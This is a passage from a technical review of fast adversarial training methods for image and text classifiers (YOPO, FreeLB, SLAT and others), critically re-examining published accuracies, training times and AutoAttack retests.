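Keeping the pixels within the valid range of brightness is also a form of clipping to a box, so the equivalence still holds. It is only approximate if the limit applies to the perturbation's overall length, which confines the perturbation to a ball. For example, a two-dimensional perturbation limited to length 1 might start at (0, 1). Two steps of length 1 to the right, each followed by a return to the circle of radius 1, end at about (0.92, 0.38). A single step of length 2, followed by one return, ends at about (0.89, 0.45).

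For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, however, the equivalence is exact. In YOPO-5-3, three steps of 2/255 become one of 6/255, so its fifteen updates amount to five full-gradient steps of that size. YOPO-3-5 makes three steps of 10/255, which is more than the maximum allowed perturbation of 8/255. Each step therefore moves a pixel's perturbation to the limit unless it began more than 2/255 from zero on the opposite side. The attack then resembles FGSM repeated three times. In TRADES-YOPO-3-4, the twelve first-layer updates likewise reduce to three steps, each four times as long.

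The general algorithm does no better. For a linear first layer, the perturbation that minimises $H_0$ over the box is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(v)$ at every pixel where $v$ is not zero. Computing it requires no iterative search, and the result is a jump to a corner of the box.

This changes the likely explanation for the accuracies and training times that Zhang and colleagues measured, but not the measurements themselves. On these networks, YOPO saves computation by taking fewer, longer attack steps and by using every full pass to update the weights. A larger step size would contribute as much as the passes through the first layer. The natural control would be YOPO-5-1 with steps of 6/255, which should match YOPO-5-3 apart from random variation. Zhang and colleagues compare PGD with different numbers of steps but report no comparison of step sizes.

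The equivalence also gives a simpler interpretation of Seidman and colleagues' theory. When the first layer is linear, increasing $n$ only lengthens the step, so their warning against a large $n$ means only that gradient ascent overshoots when its steps are too long.

Extending $f_0$ to include the next ReLU would break the equivalence. The derivative of $f_0$ would then change whenever an activation crossed zero, and the inner updates could reflect that change. This would add very little computation, but the updates would still not account for changes in any of the later layers.

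### A test with a nonlinear first part

Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem in their comparison by choosing a larger $f_0$. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model made of a stack of transformer blocks, and let $f_0$ include everything up to the output of the first block. A transformer block is nonlinear, so its derivative changes with the perturbation.

Zhu and colleagues compared YOPO with FreeLB-3, which takes three full-gradient steps on the word embeddings, adds up the weight gradients from all three, and then updates the weights once. FreeLB-3 is in effect a form of YOPO-3-1, so it is a good baseline for judging the extra inner updates. They divided YOPO's step size by $n$ so that both methods could move the perturbation equally far in total. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to split each step into smaller ones and recompute the first block's derivative in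 between.

The table gives the median score of five runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable in CoLA, and whether two sentences mean the same thing in MRPC. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

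| Training method | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
| FreeLB-3 | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |
| YOPO-3-2 | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
| YOPO-3-3 | 87.05 (0.20) | 69.91 (1.16) | 90.69 (0.37) |

FreeLB has the higher median in all six comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the extra updates are unnecessary. Five runs are too few to settle any single comparison, since the gaps range from 0.72 to 1.21 points and most of the standard deviations lie between 0.6 and 1.4 points. The agreement across comparisons is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all six use the same three sets of FreeLB runs and so aren't independent.

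A small choice about dropout mattered about as much as the extra updates. RoBERTa's fine-tuning uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each pass. FreeLB keeps the same part switched off for all three attack steps, so that they attack the same network. Without this, its median fell to 87.14 on RTE, 69.31 on CoLA and 90.93 on MRPC. The CoLA figure is below both YOPO results.

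The settings may also have favoured FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues used the hyperparameters they had chosen for FreeLB, changed only the step size for YOPO, and left a full search for both methods to future work. Dividing the step size by $n$ is a fair way to isolate the effect of smaller steps, but it removes the extra distance that YOPO's inner updates normally move the perturbation.

The gaps between FreeLB and YOPO were smaller in further runs that left YOPO's step size undivided. On STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, FreeLB scored 92.67 and both versions of YOPO scored 92.60. On MNLI, a large entailment test, FreeLB scored 90.61 and the two versions of YOPO scored 90.59 and 90.45. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the longer total step may explain the smaller gaps. However, these runs used five GLUE tasks that are not in the table, so the change of tasks could equally be responsible.

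All these scores measure performance on clean text, which FreeLB was meant to improve. They do not measure robustness, and a method with clean accuracy a point lower could still resist attacks better. Zhu and colleagues did measure how far a strong attack on the embeddings could raise the loss, but only for models trained by ordinary fine-tuning, PGD and FreeLB.

Neither paper establishes whether a nonlinear $f_0$ would help an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the linearity of the first convolution and report no results for a deeper split, while Zhu and colleagues experiment only on text. A direct test would be to train the same ResNet twice, with $f_0$ ending before the first ReLU in one run and after it in the other, keep $m$ and the total step length equal, and compare robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

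## How robust YOPO-trained image classifiers are

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that YOPO produced image classifiers about as robust as those from multi-step PGD training, in less than a fifth of the time. Later results conflict. Croce and Hein retrained a YOPO classifier and measured 44.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, slightly more than for a comparable PGD-trained model. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, measured only 32.79%, about 16 points below their PGD baseline. However, the training times they reported suggest that their YOPO models received too little training.

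### The original results

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-layer network for 55 epochs with each method, using $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They tested it with PGD-40 and with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, an older optimisation-based attack. YOPO-5-10 kept 96.27% accuracy under PGD-40 and 93.56% under CW, almost the same as training with PGD-40, which gave 96.56% and 93.52%. Training with PGD-10 did much worse, with 77.00% and 82.00%. YOPO reached its final level within 250 seconds, while PGD-40 took more than 1,250.

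The MNIST figures may somewhat overstate robustness because both attacks rely on gradients. Croce and Hein did not test YOPO on MNIST, but they found that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was usually the strongest attack in AutoAttack on that dataset. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of eight of the nine MNIST classifiers they tested by between 1 and 7 percentage points, and the ninth lost all its robustness.

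Zhang and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet18 (a variant of the mid-sized ResNet-18) and the much larger Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. They attacked both with PGD-20, using $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and steps of 2/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the training time of the larger network. Free-8 is free adversarial training that repeats each batch eight times.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | Wide ResNet-34, clean | Wide ResNet-34, PGD-20 | Wide ResNet-34, minutes |
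|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 95.03 | 0.00 | 233 |
| PGD-3 | 88.19 | 32.51 | 90.07 | 39.18 | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 86.63 | 37.78 | 89.65 | 43.85 | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 84.82 | 41.61 | 87.30 | 47.04 | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | – | – | 86.29 | 47.00 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 82.14 | 38.18 | 87.27 | 43.04 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 83.99 | 44.72 | 86.70 | 47.98 | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was the most robust model on both networks, although it beat PGD-10 by less than one point on Wide ResNet-34. YOPO-3-5 trained even faster than YOPO-5-3, but its robust accuracy was about five points lower. Free-8's robust accuracy was within a point of YOPO-5-3's, but it took 40% longer to train. Zhang and colleagues ran Free-8 with its developers' code, so some of the difference in training time may be due to the software.

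The table gives one figure per method and no measure of how much results varied between training runs. The three-point lead over PGD-10 on ResNet-18 also depends on a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues' PGD-10 model had 41.61% accuracy under PGD-20, while Teymourian and colleagues' ResNet-18, also trained with PGD-10, had 46.46% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 79.17%, so it may have traded some accuracy for robustness.

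### Where the time saving comes from

YOPO-5-3 trained Wide ResNet-34 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10, partly because it trained for 40 epochs instead of 105. Dividing the total times that Zhang and colleagues report by the number of epochs gives the time per epoch:

| Training method | Total minutes | Epochs | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 1,134 | 105 | 10.8 |
| PGD-5 | 1,574 | 105 | 15.0 |
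| PGD-10 | 2,713 | 105 | 25.8 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 299 | 40 | 7.5 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 40 | 11.9 |

For the same number of epochs, YOPO-5-3 is only 2.2 times as fast as PGD-10, close to the factor of 2.1 expected from the number of full passes. The rest of its speedup comes from a shorter training schedule.

The comparison with PGD-5 shows the effect of the schedule more clearly. Zhang and colleagues note that PGD-5 and YOPO-5-3 require about the same computation per epoch, and by the division above, a YOPO epoch takes only about a fifth less time. But PGD-5's full training run took 3.3 times as long. If PGD-5 had also trained for 40 epochs, it would have finished in about 600 minutes instead of 1,574.

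The network trained with PGD-5 was also four points less robust than the one trained with YOPO-5-3, even though both methods compute the full gradient five times per batch. The results can't isolate the cause, because YOPO also used five weight gradients per batch instead of one, a different learning rate and a different number of epochs. In addition, its fifteen small updates to the perturbation amounted to five long steps, because the network's first layer is linear.

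In the experiments with TRADES, every model trained on the same schedule. Zhang and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18 and obtained these results on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-10 | 86.14 | 44.50 | 58.40 | 633 |
| TRADES-YOPO-3-4 | 87.82 | 46.13 | 59.48 | 259 |
| TRADES-YOPO-2-5 | 88.15 | 42.48 | 59.25 | 218 |

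TRADES-YOPO-3-4 was 2.4 times as fast as TRADES-10 and scored slightly higher on all three measures. This speedup is close to the main experiment's 2.2 times after adjusting for the number of epochs, and well below the headline figure of four to five times.

Reducing the full attack passes from three to two saved only another 41 minutes and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 3.7 points. Accuracy under CW barely changed, which illustrates how weak a test that attack is here. Every TRADES model kept more than 58% accuracy under CW, but none kept more than 47% under PGD-20.

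### The retest with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included YOPO in their 2020 survey of published defences. They did not have a trained model from Zhang and colleagues, so they trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 with the published code. Its clean accuracy was 87.20%, close to the 86.70% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.83%, which is 3.15 points lower than the 47.98% originally reported under PGD-20.

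Part of the difference comes from a longer search. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 100 steps from five random starting points, with steps a quarter the size of $\varepsilon$, the model's accuracy was 46.08%. AutoAttack lowered it by a further 1.25 points, to 44.83%. One of AutoAttack's component attacks, a version of PGD that uses a scale-independent loss and targets particular wrong classes, lowered accuracy to 44.85% on its own.

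There is little sign of gradient masking. Square Attack was much less effective than the gradient-based attacks and left the model with 55.08% accuracy. If the gradients had been misleading, the gap would probably have been smaller or reversed. The YOPO model's robustness therefore seems real, though PGD-20 slightly overestimated it.

Other adversarially trained models had similar drops. The table compares YOPO with three of them from the same survey, all on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The fast FGSM model comes from *Fast is better than free* and uses one attack step from a random start.

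| Model | Network | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOPO | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.20 | 47.98 | 44.83 |
| PGD, from Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| Free adversarial training | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 86.11 | 46.19 | 41.47 |
| Fast FGSM | ResNet-18 | 83.34 | 46.06 | 43.21 |

YOPO leads the PGD model by 0.79 points. Because each row describes a single trained model, that lead is too small to show that YOPO is better, but it supports the claim that the two are about equally robust. YOPO's lead over free adversarial training grew from less than two points to more than three. The comparison with fast FGSM is less favourable to YOPO, because the fast FGSM model came within two points of it with a smaller network and a one-step attack.

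### The rerun by Park and Lee

Park and Lee retrained several fast methods to compare them with their own, which perturbs hidden layers. They used Wide ResNet-28-10, which has slightly fewer layers than the network in the original experiments. Their strongest PGD attack, PGD-50-10, takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with the reported variation after the ± sign.

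| Training method | Minutes | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 383.2 | 84.86 ± 0.16 | 48.65 ± 0.08 | 51.63 ± 0.13 |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 119.4 | 76.57 ± 0.19 | 41.02 ± 0.20 | 44.15 ± 0.30 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 62.5 | 82.35 ± 1.78 | 32.79 ± 3.65 | 34.23 ± 3.61 |
| FGSM | 100.5 | 87.42 ± 1.08 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

YOPO was far less robust than PGD-7 and free adversarial training, and its results varied much more, but it did not collapse as FGSM did.

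Under AutoAttack, YOPO scored 44.83% and PGD training 44.04% in the survey by Croce and Hein. In the rerun, YOPO scored 32.79% and PGD training 48.65%. YOPO thus went from 0.79 points ahead to 15.86 points behind, a change of 16.65 points. YOPO's decline accounts for 12.04 of these points, and the better PGD model for the other 4.61.

The way Park and Lee trained YOPO is a more likely explanation for that decline than the change of network. Wide ResNet-28-10 is only slightly smaller than Wide ResNet-34-10, and PGD training produced a more robust model on it than Mądry and colleagues had obtained with the larger network. A stronger attack can't explain the decline, because both figures come from AutoAttack.

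Park and Lee trained every method for 30 epochs, except free adversarial training, which ran for 72. They raised the learning rate from 0 to 0.2 over the first 12 epochs and then lowered it back to 0. Zhang and colleagues had trained YOPO-5-3 for 40 epochs with an initial rate of only 0.04, which offset the summing of five weight gradients in each update. Park and Lee say they followed the settings in the original papers but do not mention using a lower rate for YOPO. If they did not lower it, the largest weight updates were about five times too big, which could explain why the results varied so much.

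### Signs of too little training

The training times point to a more serious problem. PGD-7 makes eight full passes per batch and took 383.2 minutes for 30 epochs, or about 1.6 minutes for each pass through the data. FGSM makes two passes per batch and took nearly the same time per pass. At this rate, YOPO-5-3, which makes five full passes per batch, would take at least 240 minutes for 30 epochs, but Park and Lee report 62.5 minutes.

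The same discrepancy appears on their other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where YOPO took about 65% as long as FGSM despite needing more than twice as many full passes. A typing error in one row is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Hardware can't explain it either, because they ran all the experiments on the same type of graphics card, but more efficient code might account for some of the difference.

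The way Park and Lee counted epochs may explain this. Free adversarial training took 119.4 minutes for 72 epochs, which is also about 1.7 minutes per epoch, the time one full pass takes. Each of its eight repetitions of a batch must therefore have counted towards the number of epochs. If they counted YOPO's five rounds the same way, its 30 epochs covered the training data only six times. The full passes would then have taken about 50 minutes, leaving some time for the first-layer updates.

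Six runs through the data would also mean far fewer weight updates, because YOPO updates the weights only once per batch. With 50,000 training images and batches of 128, that comes to about 2,300 updates, compared with about 7,800 in the original experiment and 11,700 for PGD-7 in the rerun.

The accuracy on clean images fits this explanation. Training against an attack that is too weak usually raises clean accuracy, as the original PGD-3 and PGD-10 results show, but YOPO's clean accuracy in the rerun was more than four points below the original figure. A model that is worse on both clean and attacked images has more likely trained badly or too briefly. This is still an inference from the published times, and only a new run with a known number of updates could confirm it.

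The rerun's results for the other datasets are less reliable still. The table compares YOPO with PGD-7 on both, in per cent:

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 | 59.59 | 29.58 | 26.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | YOPO-5-3 | **51.45** | 15.23 | **13.94** |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-7 | 48.92 | 23.05 | 18.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet | YOPO-5-3 | **51.45** | 15.08 | **13.94** |

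YOPO's average clean accuracy and average accuracy under AutoAttack are exactly the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which may be a copying error. PGD-7's clean accuracy is more than ten points lower on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, so it would be surprising if YOPO's didn't drop at all. The Tiny ImageNet row looks more doubtful because YOPO's clean accuracy there is higher than PGD-7's, but it's impossible to tell from the figures alone which row is wrong, so neither should count as evidence about YOPO.

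### Comparison with a shorter PGD schedule

The rerun is a poor test of YOPO, but its PGD baseline weakens the case for the method. Park and Lee's model reached 48.65% accuracy under AutoAttack after only 30 epochs of PGD-7 training, so PGD does not need 105 epochs to produce a robust model. Most of YOPO's original speed advantage depended on comparison with that 105-epoch schedule.

Training for 30 epochs with PGD-7 takes 30 × 8 = 240 full passes per batch, while 40 epochs with YOPO-5-3 take about 212, a saving of only 12%. This saving disappears if the attack steps skip the weight gradients. At two units of compute for a pass without weight gradients and three for a pass with them, PGD-7 needs 510 units and YOPO-5-3 about 624.

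This comparison combines experiments with different networks and learning-rate schedules, so it doesn't show which method is faster. YOPO might also need fewer than 40 epochs, which Zhang and colleagues describe as much longer than necessary. A fair test would tune each method's schedule separately and compare their accuracy under AutoAttack for the same training time. It should also include one-step methods. Teymourian and colleagues' N-FGSM model, a ResNet-18 trained with only two passes per batch, kept 43.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point less than YOPO's Wide ResNet-34-10.

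Other defences have since become far more robust than either YOPO or standard PGD training. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, tested the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. In January 2022, the best CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 22 percentage points more than the retrained YOPO model. Their own set of attacks lowered this only to 66.53%.

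The gap on CIFAR-100 is also large. The top model on RobustBench has 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.00% for Park and Lee's PGD-7 model. The RobustBench model is a much larger network and was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images.

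## Perturbing hidden layers of image classifiers in one backward pass

An FGSM attack uses only the gradient at the pixels, but the same backward pass also computes the gradient at every hidden layer. Each gradient gives a direction to move that layer's activations to raise the loss, so an adversary can perturb many layers at once with about the same computation as a one-step attack on the input.

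### Reusing the previous batch's gradients

Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, did without a separate attack pass altogether. Their method perturbs the activations of each batch with gradients saved from the batch before it. One training step runs as follows:

1. Run the new batch forward, adding the saved perturbation to the activations of each chosen layer.
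2. Run backward from the loss to get the weight gradients and the gradient at each chosen layer.
3. Update the weights, and save the signs of the layer gradients for the next batch.

If $h_c^t$ stands for the activations of layer $c$ on batch $t$, and $r_c^t$ for the saved signs, then

$$\tilde h_c^{\,t} = h_c^{\,t} + \epsilon\, r_c^{\,t}, \qquad r_c^{\,t+1} = \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{h_c} L^{t}$$

The first batch has no perturbation. In each convolutional block, the method perturbs the activations just after batch normalisation, which rescales them, and adjusts $\epsilon$ to the range of the gradients at that layer. The trained network runs without perturbations. Each batch takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training, but the method also needs memory to store one sign per perturbed activation.

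Each image receives a perturbation computed for a different image, usually one of another class. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that this moves its activations towards a wrong class. The argument is loose, because the saved gradient points away from the earlier image's class, which need not be a harmful direction for the new image. Still, on a small CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way, perturbing all layers with saved gradients at $\epsilon = 0.1$ cut accuracy from 92.4% to 21.72%, while FGSM on the input cut it to 41.58%. This doesn't show that saved gradients are better directions than fresh ones, because an attack on several layers can change more than an attack on one. Saved gradients applied to the input alone had almost no effect.

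### Better clean accuracy, but only a weak test of robustness

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The table gives their average clean accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, layerwise | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 92.1 | 92.65 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 90.27 | 91.1 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
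| ResNet-56 | 91.53 | 94.1 | 68.2 | 71.4 |

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older and smaller network, rose from 56.1% to 59.2%. On CIFAR-100, the error of a Wide ResNet fell from a published 19.25% to 17.1%. The CIFAR-100 run used a variant whose loss averages the results with and without perturbations, so it processes every batch twice and, unlike the basic method, needs extra computation.

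They tested robustness only against FGSM. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for several values of the attack's $\epsilon$. They standardised the images before training, so these $\epsilon$ values may not be on the same scale as the usual 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | $\epsilon = 0.02$ | $\epsilon = 0.06$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
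| FGSM on the input | 88.7 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| Hidden layers, current gradients, averaged loss | 90.9 | 87.79 | 79.65 | 69.92 |
| Hidden layers, saved gradients, averaged loss | 91.5 | 86.07 | 75.72 | 64.76 |
| Hidden layers, saved gradients | 91.2 | 87.95 | 79.11 | 68.37 |

Training on hidden perturbations roughly doubled accuracy under the largest attack, but training on perturbed inputs helped more. Among the models trained with the averaged loss, the one that used current gradients was about five points more accurate at $\epsilon = 0.1$ than the one that used gradients saved from the previous batch.

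These results don't show that the model is robust to a stronger attack, because a model with catastrophic overfitting would also do well under FGSM. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report no multi-step attack that would rule out catastrophic overfitting.

### How SLAT works

Park and Lee used the current batch's gradients and aimed directly at robustness. Their method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), perturbs the input and a few early hidden layers together. Write $h_k$ for the activations at layer $k$, with $h_0 = x$ for the input, and $K$ for the set of layers to perturb. For each batch, SLAT does the following:

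1. Run the clean images forward and backward, and keep the gradient $g_k = \nabla_{h_k} L$ at every layer in $K$.
2. Compute a perturbation $\delta_k = \eta_k\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_k)$ for each of these layers, where $\eta_k$ is the step size.
3. Run the images forward again, adding each $\delta_k$ when the computation reaches layer $k$.
4. Run backward from the resulting loss and update the weights.

FGSM also needs two forward and two backward passes, so the hidden perturbations add very little computation. In the main experiments, $K$ contained the input and the ends of the first two groups of layers in a Wide ResNet-28-10, and every $\eta_k$ was 8/255, the usual limit for pixels. Hidden activations have no fixed scale, so there is no particular reason for this limit to suit them, but Park and Lee found that it worked well enough and did not tune it for each layer.

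SLAT computes all the perturbations from the same clean pass, so it does not account for how the perturbed input shifts a hidden layer's activations when it computes that layer's perturbation.

### The implicit gradient penalty

To see what this training does to the network, suppose that the perturbations are very small. Moving the activations at layer $k$ by $\delta_k$ then changes the loss by about $g_k\cdot\delta_k$, and the effects of the different layers add up:

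$$L_{\text{perturbed}} \approx L_{\text{clean}} + \sum_{k\in K} g_k\cdot\delta_k$$

Since $\delta_k$ is $\eta_k$ times the sign of $g_k$, every product in $g_k\cdot\delta_k$ is positive or zero. The sum is $\eta_k$ times the total of the gradient's absolute values, which is its $\ell_1$ norm:

$$L_{\text{perturbed}} \approx L_{\text{clean}} + \sum_{k\in K}\eta_k\,\|g_k\|_1$$

For example, suppose a layer has three activations with gradient $(3, -1, 0.5)$ and the step size is 0.1. The perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, and the loss rises by about 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45, which is the step size times the gradient's $L_1$ norm of 4.5. To reduce the perturbed loss, training has to reduce the clean loss, the gradients, or both.

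Penalizing the gradients explicitly would require differentiating the gradient computation, which takes additional backward passes. SLAT achieves the same effect to first order with an ordinary weight update on perturbed activations.

### Why a flatter loss should help

FGSM relies on the loss rising linearly from the clean image to the edge of the allowed region. If it does, FGSM's single step reaches the worst point in the region, and more steps wouldn't help. If the loss curves, it may peak partway and be low again at the edge. A network trained only on points at the edge can then look robust while remaining vulnerable between there and the clean image. Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in their collapsed model.

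Park and Lee argue that SLAT's penalty keeps the loss close to a straight line. The error of a straight-line approximation depends mainly on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. They approximate it by the outer product of the gradient with itself, $H \approx gg^{\top}$. For any small shift $u$ of the activations, this gives

$$u^{\top}Hu \;\approx\; (g\cdot u)^2 \;\le\; \|u\|_2^2\,\|g\|_1^2$$

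On this approximation, a small gradient implies little curvature, so reducing the gradient should also make the one-step attack more accurate.

The approximation can fail badly. For example, a loss of $50u^2$, where $u$ is a single activation, has zero gradient at $u = 0$, so the approximation gives a curvature of zero there. But the true second derivative is 100, and a shift of 0.2 raises the loss by 2. A penalty on the gradient at the clean image would not detect this.

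The assumption of small perturbations is a deeper problem. When $K$ contains only the input, SLAT is FGSM, and the same derivation gives FGSM a penalty on the input gradient. FGSM still collapses, because the first-order formula no longer approximates the training objective once the loss curves sharply within the allowed region. The derivation alone therefore cannot explain why SLAT avoids collapse. Any protection has to come from the additional terms for the hidden layers, and only experiments can show whether those terms keep the network close enough to linear.

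Park and Lee's measurements on CIFAR-10 support their explanation. After training, SLAT's gradients had smaller $\ell_1$ norms than those of the other methods they compared, at the input and at both perturbed hidden layers. Its loss rose almost linearly in the attack direction, while the losses of the collapsed models curved sharply. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy, dropped suddenly just as models lost their robustness.

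These measurements don't show whether the curvature causes the collapse or only accompanies it, and later work proposes other causes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, divided each batch into four groups by the model's confidence and doubled the perturbation limit for one group at a time. The model tolerated larger perturbations of high-confidence images, but became more prone to collapse when the limit was doubled for low-confidence images, most of which it misclassified. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares a collapsed model to one with a backdoor, which relies on trigger-like features carried along specialised paths in the network. Neither account rules out a loss of linearity, but both suggest that SLAT may address only part of the problem.

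### SLAT's robustness on CIFAR-10

The table compares SLAT with four one-step methods that perturb only the input. FGSM-RS starts from a random point. FGSM-CKPT, from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee), checks several points along the attack direction and can use a shorter step. FGSM-GA adds an explicit penalty for poor gradient alignment. Accuracies are in per cent.

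| Training method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 100.5 |
| FGSM-RS | 90.76 | 3.90 | 0.44 | 99.7 |
| FGSM-CKPT | 89.32 | 40.83 | 39.38 | 121.4 |
| SLAT | 85.91 | 47.06 | 44.62 | 104.6 |
| FGSM-GA | 82.88 | 48.90 | 46.22 | 297.9 |

SLAT took only 4% longer to train than FGSM and had 44.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for FGSM. FGSM-GA was 1.6 points more robust than SLAT but took almost three times as long and lost three points of clean accuracy. PGD-7 was four points more robust than SLAT and took 3.7 times as long. SLAT's accuracy under AutoAttack reportedly varied by only 0.11 points between runs. Since AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, gradient masking is unlikely to explain SLAT's score.

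The results for the other one-step methods depend on the training schedule. Park and Lee reproduced the published robustness of FGSM-RS with its original settings, but that robustness collapsed when they trained for 30 epochs. They also had to raise FGSM-GA's penalty strength from the published 0.2 to 1.0 to prevent collapse. The table therefore shows that SLAT is more reliable than FGSM-RS on this schedule, but not that FGSM-RS always fails.

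SLAT also remained robust on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.02%, compared with 24.07% for FGSM-GA and 0.09% for FGSM-CKPT. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 16.38%, compared with 18.34% for FGSM-GA. FGSM averaged 6.63% there with a variation of 9.38 points, which suggests that it collapsed in only some runs.

### Removing the hidden perturbations

Park and Lee compared versions of the method with and without hidden-layer perturbations to test how much of this robustness comes from them. The table's first three columns describe the training attack, and the last two give CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

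| Input step | Random start | Hidden perturbations | Clean | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | No | No | 87.42 | 0.01 |
| 7.2/255 | No | No | 90.87 | 3.09 |
| Random start, then 10/255 | Yes | No | 90.76 | 3.90 |
| As in FGSM-RS | Yes | Yes | 82.87 | 44.95 |
| 8/255 | No | Yes | 85.91 | 47.06 |

Hidden perturbations raised accuracy under attack by about 47 points for FGSM and 41 points for FGSM-RS. Slightly shortening the input step had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that the hidden perturbations prevented the collapse, although only when they included early layers.

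The result is weaker evidence that the perturbations worked through the gradient penalty. Random noise in the hidden layers might also have prevented the collapse, as strong input noise does for N-FGSM, and Park and Lee report no such control. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports one in a different setting, where a ResNet-50 was given trojans (hidden triggers that cause a wrong label) and then fine-tuned on ImageNet for one epoch. Adversarial perturbations of the last activations before pooling gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than random ones, both against the trojans and against 18 types of attack not used in training. This is evidence that chosen directions work better than noise, but it is little evidence about catastrophic overfitting when training from scratch.

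### Later methods and missing retests

Recent papers use parts of SLAT's approach. *DeepDefense* (2025) acts on several layers but replaces perturbations with an explicit penalty, which encourages the gradient at each layer to point in the same direction as the features. When the two align, a shift at right angles to the features has no first-order effect on the loss. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) learns perturbations for any hidden layer, including some that lower the loss, but aims for better generalisation rather than resistance to attack. Outside image classification, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses a one-step attack on features and limits the perturbation of each block of features to 25% of that block's average absolute value. This avoids SLAT's assumption that one step size suits every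 layer.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, flatten the loss using only the network's final scores. Writing $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ for the change in these scores, they replace the adversarial loss with an upper bound:

$$L\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; L\big(f(x)\big) + \Delta\cdot\nabla_f L\big(f(x)\big) + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

This bound avoids both approximations in SLAT's derivation. It holds for perturbations of any size because the cross-entropy loss has limited curvature as a function of the scores, no matter how sharply the network itself curves. But it applies only to the perturbation the training attack found, so it can't guarantee a low loss elsewhere in the allowed region.

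Neither of the main recent comparisons of fast methods includes SLAT. Zhao and colleagues compare their method with thirteen others, and Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty in *FastAT Benchmark*. The evidence for SLAT's robustness therefore still comes mainly from Park and Lee's own experiments.

Pan and Yao's results show what SLAT would now have to compete with. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with each method, using three random seeds. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy in per cent.

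| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
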